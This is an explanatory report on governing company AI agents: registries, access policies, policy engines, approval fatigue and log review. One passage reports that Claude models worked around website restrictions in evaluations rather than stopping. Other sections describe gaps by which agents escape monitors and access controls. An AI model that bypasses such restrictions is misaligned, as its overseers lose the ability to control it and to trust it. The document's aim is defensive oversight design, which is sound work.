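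## Company registries of agents

If the insurer decides to keep the claims handler's script, someone has to take responsibility for it, restrict its access and add it to the registry. The entry then has to stay accurate as people change jobs and developers change the script. Vendors use the word "registry" both for products that only list agents and for products that can also help block agents that aren't on the list.

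### What an entry contains

An entry should let someone who has never come across the agent find out who is responsible for it and what damage it could do. For the insurer's payout sub-agent it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of household claims, by name, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Work out payouts for spoiled food and prepare payments for approval |
| Started by | The claims orchestrator only |
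| Model | One exact version; any change needs a new review |
| Tools | Read a claim file, calculate a payout, create a payment |
| Permissions | One claim at a time, up to 500 dollars, to the customer's existing account |
| Memory | Notes expire after 30 days; nothing saved from attachments |
| Limits | 25 steps; one helper, without the payment tool |
| Identity | Its own credential, separate from the orchestrator's |
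| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |

An agent's owner should be someone with the authority to switch it off, who may not be its developer. Commercial registries don't always export an agent's tools, permissions or expiry date. Administrators can download a spreadsheet from Microsoft's registry, but its listed fields include none of these, although they do include the developer's user ID, the creation date and the version. If the export takes a minute, the file contains only the data collected by then, so an auditor should check the number of rows against the number on screen.

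The model field needs an exact version because some model names refer to whichever version is newest. An entry that uses one of these names stays the same when the model behind it changes. In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) found one such name, "gpt-4o-latest", in a test of their governance software.

An expiry date in a registry entry is effective only if the agent's credential expires on the same day. Otherwise, the agent keeps running after its entry has lapsed.

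### Comparing the list with what is running

Software can fill in much of a registry. A connector logs in to a platform where the company builds agents and copies the platform's list of them. Software can also search activity logs for unregistered agents. Either way, someone then has to reconcile the results with the registry.

Let $R$ be the set of registered agents and $O$ the set that the software has observed. Reconciliation produces three lists:

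- $O \setminus R$, the agents observed but not registered. Someone has to register them or stop them.
- $R \setminus O$, the agents registered but not observed. They may be retired, or they may run once a year, or they may run somewhere the software can't reach. Deleting these entries automatically would be a mistake.
- Agents in both sets whose details differ, such as a payout sub-agent that has gained a tool since its last review.

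The comparison depends on matching names. The payout sub-agent may have one name on the cloud platform and another in the monitoring logs, and it may appear in the payment log only as a service account. Without a common identifier, the software could count it three times, or mistake an unregistered agent for a registered one.

### Microsoft's registry and its access policies

Microsoft's agent registry is part of Agent 365, while Entra, the company's identity service, issues agent identities and the tokens that agents present to other systems. According to Microsoft, the registry also includes agents without an Entra identity. Entra therefore cannot refuse these agents, even though they are listed. Microsoft calls them "registry-only agents", according to *The Agent Registry*, a guide from the security company Semperis.

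Microsoft's registry covers agents that work with Microsoft 365 Copilot, whether they come from Microsoft, its partners or the customer's own staff. In May 2026, Microsoft added preview connections to Amazon's and Google's agent platforms, along with discovery of agents on Windows computers. An agent on any other platform is not listed until someone registers it.

Refusing unlisted agents, as official guidance recommends, takes a separate policy in Entra. In Microsoft's instructions, an administrator:

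1. creates a policy that covers all agent identities and all resources;
2. exempts the agents that the organisation has approved;
3. sets the policy to block everything else;
4. runs it in report-only mode, to find out what it would have blocked;
5. turns it on.

After that, Entra denies an unapproved agent's request for a token to access the claims files, for example. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent identity by default, so a company that skips these steps has only a list of agents.

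Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* lists several gaps. An agent that uses an API key, a fixed password for a service, bypasses Entra. An agent acting for a signed-in employee gets a token in the employee's name, so Entra applies the employee's policies instead of the block on agents. Agents that have their own user accounts, with a mailbox and chat access, need a second policy. That policy currently covers all such accounts together, so the insurer couldn't use it to approve one and refuse the rest. Entra also checks policies only when an agent requests a token, so a newly blocked agent may keep working until its current token expires, unless a critical event triggers an earlier check.

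The approved list in the policy is separate from the registry, so the insurer has to keep the two consistent. It also has to pay for the policy, because access policies for agents need Agent 365, which costs 15 dollars per user per month by itself, and they usually need other licences too. Microsoft requires no particular licence to view the list of agents.

### MuleSoft's scanners

MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells software that connects other software. Its scanners log in to agent platforms with read-only access, convert each agent's description to a common format and add it to a registry. *Discovering and Cataloging External Agents with Scanners* lists six sources, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and MuleSoft has since added Salesforce's Agentforce.

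Salesforce advertised scanners that "constantly patrol" these platforms, but according to the technical documentation, MuleSoft limits a scanner to one run a day, with a maximum of 1,200 agents and six hours per run. A scanner that reaches either limit saves its progress and continues at the next run. Covering a platform with 6,000 agents would therefore take at least five days, and a scanner may miss an agent that someone creates and deletes on the same day.

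Each scan overwrites manual changes to the entries and restores any agent deleted from the registry. This prevents someone from hiding a running agent by deleting its entry. It also means that if the platform has the wrong description of the payout sub-agent, a correction made in MuleSoft lasts only until the next scan, so the insurer has to correct it on the platform.

The scanners can't find agents on a platform that nobody has connected. Staff can add home-built agents by entering a web address, as Express Computer reports, but the handler's script has no web address.

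The scanners only list agents. MuleSoft can also change access policies on three brands of API gateway, which is software that requests to a service pass through. MuleSoft's *Adding Scanners from Providers* lists Azure API Management, Google Apigee and Kong Gateway. The insurer could put its payment service behind one of these gateways and restrict who may call it. The gateway itself would then refuse unauthorized requests, but only those that pass through it.

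### A tool that spans platforms

Agent Management, from the software company Dataiku, is a separate product for companies whose agents run on many platforms. According to Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents*, it lists agents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake and Dataiku in one inventory. For the riskiest agents, it also keeps a record of named risks and of tests that rerun on a schedule.

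Dataiku's product finds only agents that are on a connected platform or, if home-built, send activity records in a standard format called OpenTelemetry, though Dataiku presents it as finding every agent a company runs. It would miss the handler's script, which is not on a connected platform and sends no such records. The product flags risky agents, but the announcement mentions no way of refusing unlisted ones.

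Such a tool also tends to have less information about agents on other companies' platforms. Oracle is building a similar registry, and Goldstuck's *Oracle AI World* reports that an Oracle executive acknowledged that the governance available for outside agents differs from that for agents on Oracle's own platform.

Agents built into purchased software are another weak point. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who runs a company that sells agent governance software, says that many of these agents are on by default and that customers often can't monitor them without paying for an upgrade. Some suppliers do connect their agents to a registry. Agent 365, for example, includes agents from the customer-service company Zendesk.

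### Finding agents in activity logs

Bandara and colleagues propose finding unregistered systems through the logs developers already keep. Many teams send a record of each model call to a monitoring service such as LangSmith or Datadog so they can find faults and track costs. In the AI Trust OS design, a program regularly reads these records and checks whether the system named in each one is in the registry. If it isn't, the program creates an entry marked as pending review and a task for an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level.

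The main advantage is that developers don't have to declare anything, but the program can find only systems whose developers have set up monitoring. It would work for a team that monitors its systems but forgets to declare them, but would miss the handler's script, which sends no records.

The evaluation doesn't show how well the method works. Bandara and colleagues ran the software once, on 6 April 2026, on a workspace called Acme Financial Services. It found one unlisted item, a custom classification model in production with no owner. The model was in Amazon Bedrock's own list of models, where an ordinary connector would also have found it, and a classification model isn't necessarily an agent. The paper gives no independent count of the systems that were running, so readers can't calculate how many the software missed. Bandara and colleagues accept that using a single workspace limits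 how far the results apply.

The run also raises a privacy question, because the software searched 2,847 log records and counted 43 email addresses and 112 full names in them. It could hardly have done this without reading the text, but the design is supposed to read only technical details and never the content of prompts. An insurer with medical details in its logs would want this discrepancy explained before connecting them to the software.

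### Retiring an agent

When the insurer no longer needs the payout sub-agent, it should first withdraw the credential, then stop any copies still running, and finally decide what happens to the agent's memory. It should mark the entry as retired and keep it, because a customer may dispute a payment a year later. In Entra, an administrator can disable an identity and keep its details, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*.

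Other actions do less than their names suggest. Blocking an agent in Microsoft's registry normally stops people from using it anywhere in Microsoft 365. For agents built in SharePoint or Foundry, the block affects only Copilot Chat, so people may still be using a "blocked" agent elsewhere. Deleting an agent's identity leaves behind any user account it had. The account can't log in, but Microsoft tells administrators to remove it manually.

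Agents often keep running after their owners lose interest in them. Baum describes developers who build an agent, move to another role and forget to turn it off. Microsoft's registry counts shared agents with no owner, but it includes an agent only after its creator's account is deleted, so a developer who moves from claims to marketing still appears as the owner.

A forced renewal can clear out forgotten agents, because few people would renew an agent that nobody uses. When Microsoft replaced the interface for registering agents, it announced on 1 May 2026 that any agent not registered again by 15 June would stop working (*Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*, 2026). That deadline could also have stopped a useful agent whose owner missed the notice, so an expiry date needs reminders and a deputy who can respond to them.

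### How many organisations have an inventory

Dataiku's announcement cites IBM for the finding that fewer than one in five organisations have a complete, current inventory of their AI systems. The figure in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026) is 18%, based on a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries, conducted with the Dubai Future Foundation in late 2025 and early 2026. The report describes the inventory as "complete" in one place and "current" in another, and Dataiku combines the two words. The figure covers all kinds of AI, so a company that listed every agent but omitted a forecasting model would not count. IBM sells the type of software the report recommends.

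The claim that less than half of companies have visibility into their agents comes from SAP LeanIX (2026). The company, which sells software for tracking a business's IT, surveyed 228 enterprise architects and IT decision-makers at its own customers in March 2026. Of these, 49% reported at least partial visibility into the agents in use or the AI features available in existing applications. SAP repeated the result as visibility into "an inventory of AI agents", which is a stronger claim.

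Another team may also well keep a list that the architects have never seen, since only 34% of the companies involve architects in managing agents. Only 44% of the companies were already using agents, although most of the others were experimenting with them or planned to.

The lowest figure is from Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, which reports that 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents. This measures opinions about governance as a whole, so a company with an excellent inventory could still answer no because it was unhappy with its permissions or training.

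Much of the difference between 49%, 18% and 13% therefore comes from differences in the questions. Partial visibility is easier to achieve than a complete inventory, and an executive whose company has a complete inventory can still think its governance is poor. The respondents also differ, so subtracting one figure from another would be wrong.

IBM and SAP LeanIX both relied on what people reported, and neither checked inventories against the agents actually running. An executive who has never heard of the handler's script could sincerely report that the inventory is complete. The true share of companies with a complete inventory could easily be below 18%.

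### Objections to registration

The case for a registry is mostly practical. If researchers find a flaw in a model or tool, a company can look up which of its agents use it. If an agent sends customers the wrong letter, staff know whom to call. Measured benefits are harder to find. The IBM Institute for Business Value reports that organisations with its preferred style of governance lose 29% less to AI failures, but that style includes much more than an inventory, and executives estimated the losses themselves. Well-run companies may also have both better governance and fewer failures.

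A common objection is that entries go out of date. If 5% of entries become wrong each month and nobody corrects them, the share still right after a year is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54.$$

If the insurer checked the entries every three months, their accuracy would never fall below about 86%. Scanners can keep the record of each agent's model and tools up to date, but they can't tell whether its stated purpose is still accurate or whether its owner still pays attention to it. The insurer has to ask the owner, and an owner with 40 agents to renew may approve them all without reading the entries. Keeping fewer entries and checking each more carefully would probably work better.

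This matters even more for short-lived sub-agents. If the insurer handles 50 claims a day and each claim starts three sub-agents, giving each sub-agent its own entry would add 150 entries a day, or almost 55,000 a year, which is more than anyone would read. The insurer could also run into technical limits. If an outside platform creates identities without a signed-in user, Microsoft limits it to 250 per blueprint, which is a template for agents of one type. With one blueprint for each of the three types, the insurer would add 50 identities a day to each and reach the limit after five days, unless it kept removing old ones.

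It makes more sense to register each type of sub-agent once and give every running copy a temporary identifier in the log. The insurer then needs four entries, including the orchestrator's, and can still trace a wrong payment to a particular copy. Microsoft's blueprints support part of this, since an access policy for a blueprint also covers agents created from it later. If the insurer uses them, it has to control who may create agents from an approved blueprint, because each new agent is approved from the start.

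The most serious objection is that strict rules may lead employees to use agents in secret. SAP quotes Max Goss, an analyst at Gartner, as arguing that if employees can't work with approved tools, "they will likely go around the organization's controls". Canale and Soulis share this concern. The prediction is reasonable, but none of them has measured it, and Goss is talking about companies that block or restrict agents. Filling in a short form is a much smaller obstacle than a ban, but a form followed by a six-week wait for approval may feel like a ban.

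A company can register an agent without approving it first. Microsoft's registry lists agents that employees build and share with colleagues, and employees need an administrator's approval only to publish an agent to the whole organisation. The insurer could do the same for agents that summarise meetings or draft internal emails, but require advance approval for any agent that handles customers' medical details or payments.

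Employees would also have a reason to register their agents if unregistered ones couldn't reach the data they needed. That works only if the claims database checks which program is connecting, not just whose login it uses.

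## How production teams limit their agents

Many teams whose agents serve real users avoid the hardest control problems by giving the agents little freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five.

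In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each task but can't add a fourth. If the example insurer built its claims system this way, the payout sub-agent couldn't start a helper unless a developer had put one in the workflow, so a depth limit would rarely matter.

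### Taking tools away

Some of the interviewed teams also described how they limit the damage an agent can do:

| Method | Teams | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read but not change anything | 6 | An agent writes bug reports and proposes fixes, and engineers carry them out |
| The agent works in a sandbox or simulation | 3 | An agent rewrites code in a mirrored copy, and the team merges it after software has checked it |
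| A layer of simplified tools separates the agent from live systems | 1 | The agent never sees how the production tools work inside |
| The agent has the same permissions as its user | 1 | An assistant for cloud engineers and business staff |

Taking away a tool is a strong enforced control because no model output can restore it. If the payout sub-agent could only recommend payments, a false note in its memory would lead to a bad recommendation, which a claims officer might still catch. Copying the user's permissions has worked less well. The team that does this told Pan and colleagues that agents can bypass the settings when tools or documents have conflicting permissions.

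Teams also commonly set a hard limit on steps or model calls. They choose the number by rule of thumb, mainly to keep waiting times down, but the limit also stops a runaway loop. Seventeen of the 20 teams wrote their own agent loop, so they don't get a framework's default step limit and have no limit unless they set one.

The 68% figure describes how far agents usually got before a person intervened, not how far such limits would let them go. An agent that normally asks for help after four steps may have nothing to stop it from taking 4,000.

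### Who answered the survey

Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and events about agents. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, on an online course and on social media. Of the 306 respondents, 86 described a system in production or a pilot, and the main results cover only those 86. Every question was optional, and 60 people answered the one about steps. Even if those 60 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

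The respondents weren't a random sample, and the answers are developers' own reports rather than measurements of the running systems. Companies that had abandoned their agents are also missing from the main results. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Prototypes and research systems ran for more steps than deployed ones. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams deliberately restrict agents as they move them to production. That fits what they heard in interviews, but the survey didn't follow any system over time. Perhaps some of the less restricted prototypes never reached production.

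Interviewees' main concern was the quality of the agent's work, not security, and many thought restrictions such as read-only access also provided enough security. This is often reasonable for a read-only agent used by employees. It becomes a problem when the company later adds a payment tool, because the read-only restriction had substituted for several controls that nobody has built.

### Do agents still stop after ten steps?

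Newer data, mostly from coding, show some agents running for much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months. But the longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. They then shortened somewhat, possibly because many new users had arrived.

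People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them were still watching.

For agents that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which is an upper bound because the model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where an agent can go wrong in the most ways.

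In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users and small teams to approve each action in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. By that August, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with approval prompts switched off. One customer, the self-driving company Nuro, leaves research agents running overnight.

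Agents can run for much longer in tests. A few cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic investigated in 2026 each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but they aren't typical, because Anthropic was investigating them after something had gone wrong. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week, but that figure doesn't show how long the agent runs unattended.

The 2025 findings are therefore out of date for coding agents, at least for approval of each action. They may still hold for agents that process claims or answer customers, which the newer figures don't cover separately. The two sets of data also conflict less than they seem to, because a median of 45 seconds suggests that most coding runs are still short, and about a third of deployed agents already ran for ten steps or more in 2025.

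### Judging a whole sequence of actions

A company that wants its agents to run longer has to replace some of the human checks with software. Ordinary permissions aren't enough, because two permitted actions can combine into a forbidden one. The fraud checker is allowed to read claim files and email repair firms, but it shouldn't email a repair firm about a customer's illness.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a policy engine, which is software that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Each rule $j$ in the engine is a function

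$$\pi_j(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0, 1].$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, $P$ is the list of steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ is the next action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a record that all the company's agents share. The result is meant to be the probability that the action breaks the rule. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

One of their rules deals with data leaving the company. Every source of data gets a sensitivity level, and the engine remembers the highest level that the agent has read during the task, $\sigma_{\max}$. If the next action sends data outside the company, the rule returns

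$$\pi = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the top of the scale. For any other action it returns 0.

Say the insurer uses a scale from 0 to 5, and a customer claims for medicine that spoiled in a power cut:

| Fraud checker's next action | Highest level read so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repair firm's invoice (level 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Read the customer's medical details (level 4) | 1 | 0 |
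| Compare the dates | 4 | 0 |
| Email the repair firm | 4 | 0.8 |

If the agent had sent the same email straight after reading the invoice, the score would have been 0.2. The insurer decides what happens at each score. It might let actions below 0.5 pass, pause those from 0.5 to 0.9 for a person to decide, and block the rest. The email the agent actually tried to send would then wait for a claims officer.

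The rule is crude because the score doesn't depend on what the email says, so a note that only confirms receipt of the invoice also gets 0.8. Approval doesn't lower the score, so the engine would pause the approved email again unless the insurer wrote an exception. The rule also depends on the labels. If the fraud checker saves the medical details to persistent memory without their label and reads them back a week later, the new task looks harmless.

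When several rules apply, the engine combines them into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

If ten rules each return 0.1, the combined score is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, so the engine would pause an action even though no single rule scored it above 0.1. The formula also treats the scores as independent probabilities, which they usually aren't. In the engine that Kaptein and Khan's company, Kyvvu, is developing, the scores only indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet compared them with actual violations.

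### Routes around the engine

A policy engine can check only the actions that pass through it. If an agent writes and runs a script that reads a file and uploads it, the engine may record only one step. Kaptein and colleagues recommend limiting such agents' ability to run code, or running the code in a sandbox that the engine can monitor. They also assume that current agents don't plan their way around the rules, but call this assumption fragile.

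In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most cases, the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic later tested its automatic blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

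The insurer should therefore apply the rule on outgoing data to every route out of the company, including web forms and file uploads. If the rule covers only the email tool, a model that can't send the email may find another way to finish its task.

### What a policy engine costs

Kaptein and colleagues expect the checks to add only "modest overhead" compared with the time a model takes to respond. The engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level and the number of steps, instead of rereading the whole history at each step. But they ran no experiments and leave measuring the delay to future work. The closest figure is the 6.8 milliseconds that Ibrahim and Li measured for a typical check of a delegation chain, which is a different kind of check.

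A check that adds a few milliseconds would matter little to most of the teams in the 2025 survey, because two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. Waiting for a person to approve a paused action could take far longer than the check, particularly overnight.

The engineering work is probably the larger burden. The insurer has to label its data, route every tool through the engine and keep the engine running. If the engine fails, either every agent stops or the agents continue without checks. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulation requires the checks. An engine that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the insurer's agents would prepare no payments during those minutes.

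New rules also need testing, because a rule that seems sensible can block a lot of useful work. Kaptein and colleagues advise first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have done, then comparing the results with a representative set of past tasks before switching it on.

Much of this work is ongoing. In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) call its recurring cost a "stochastic tax" because it comes from supervising software whose behaviour varies from run to run. They suggest adding up what a company spends on evaluation, monitoring, retries, human review, delays and similar items, then dividing by the number of completed transactions. They report no measured values. If the insurer spent $6,000 a month on these items and settled 1,500 claims, the cost would be $4 a claim. That is small compared with a $250 payout, but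 may not be small compared with what the agents save.

Hydari and colleagues would spend less of this effort on harmless actions. Their traffic-light rule lets an agent sort support tickets by itself and schedule payments only within fixed limits, but requires a person to authorise any change to a production database.

### How many approvals can one person handle?

Human approval works badly when agents ask for it too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

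In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, but the command never ran. The testers refused the request in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

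The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the automatic check alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them. People might do better with their own code. Still, the gap is so large that it would probably appear in a fairer test too. The insurer could test its own claims officers with the planted errors that Reid and colleagues recommend.

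The automatic check is itself a model, so it offers no guarantee, and it missed 11% of these commands. According to Resilient Cyber, an earlier version missed 17% of real actions in which the agent went beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At that rate, an agent making 250 tool calls would be wrongly blocked about once. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

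This research contains no figure for how many approvals a claims officer can handle well in a day. Even with one approval per claim, the insurer's 50 claims a day would bring one officer to the point where the testers caught very little. But a claims officer who sees a different customer and amount each time may stay alert longer than a programmer who sees the same few commands.

Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may help. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, not safety, but users do seem to read the plans. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed reduce the review load by having a model score its confidence in each result. Experts then review the doubtful results and a random sample of the rest, which can reveal results that the model was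 wrongly confident about.

### Logs too large to read

Logging every step an agent takes is much easier than finding something in the logs. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for cases where a model had reached the internet. A simple scan for signs such as public web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them at one minute each.

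Nobody reviews the transcripts that the first stage misses. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts used an agent to find the relevant ones and missed some that also had internet access. The omission looked the same as an absence of problems until Anthropic discovered it while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator.

The insurer would have far less to search. With 50 claims a day, four agents per claim and 25 steps per agent, it would record 5,000 steps a day, or about 1.8 million a year. That is still too many for people to read, but ordinary software could check every step against fixed rules.

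The logs also contain the customer data that the controls are supposed to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the logs in two layers. Auditors could routinely see which rules applied and the engine's output, while the text of letters and medical details would be available only for investigating an incident.

### Permissions that change during a task

Longer runs leave more time for permissions to change before the agent finishes, as happened to the purchasing agent that closed a deal above its corrected limit. Waiting for approval adds to the risk. Suppose the payout sub-agent prepares a 400-dollar payment when its limit is 500 dollars, and the insurer lowers the limit to 250 dollars before the claims officer approves the payment. The officer sees a request that was within the limit when the agent made it but now exceeds it.

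Under Kaptein and colleagues' design, a changed rule applies to all agents immediately, and the log records which version was in force at each step. If a payment limit is lowered while a payment is waiting for approval, the new limit can stop that payment only if the engine checks it again after the approval, just before the money leaves. An engine that resumes the paused task without this check would pay out under the old limit.

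A permission change takes time to reach every system, even when it is made immediately. Kyvvu's engine updates its shared record with a short lag, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. If a change takes $L$ seconds to arrive and an agent acts every $g$ seconds, the agent can take about $L/g$ actions under the old permission. With a one-minute lag and an action every five seconds, one agent could take about 12 actions, and 20 agents working in parallel could take about 240.

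Those numbers are only illustrative, because Kaptein and colleagues don't report how long the lag lasts, and Pan and colleagues don't report how often agents got around conflicting permissions. The insurer can measure its own lag by withdrawing a permission halfway through a fictitious claim and counting the actions that still succeed.
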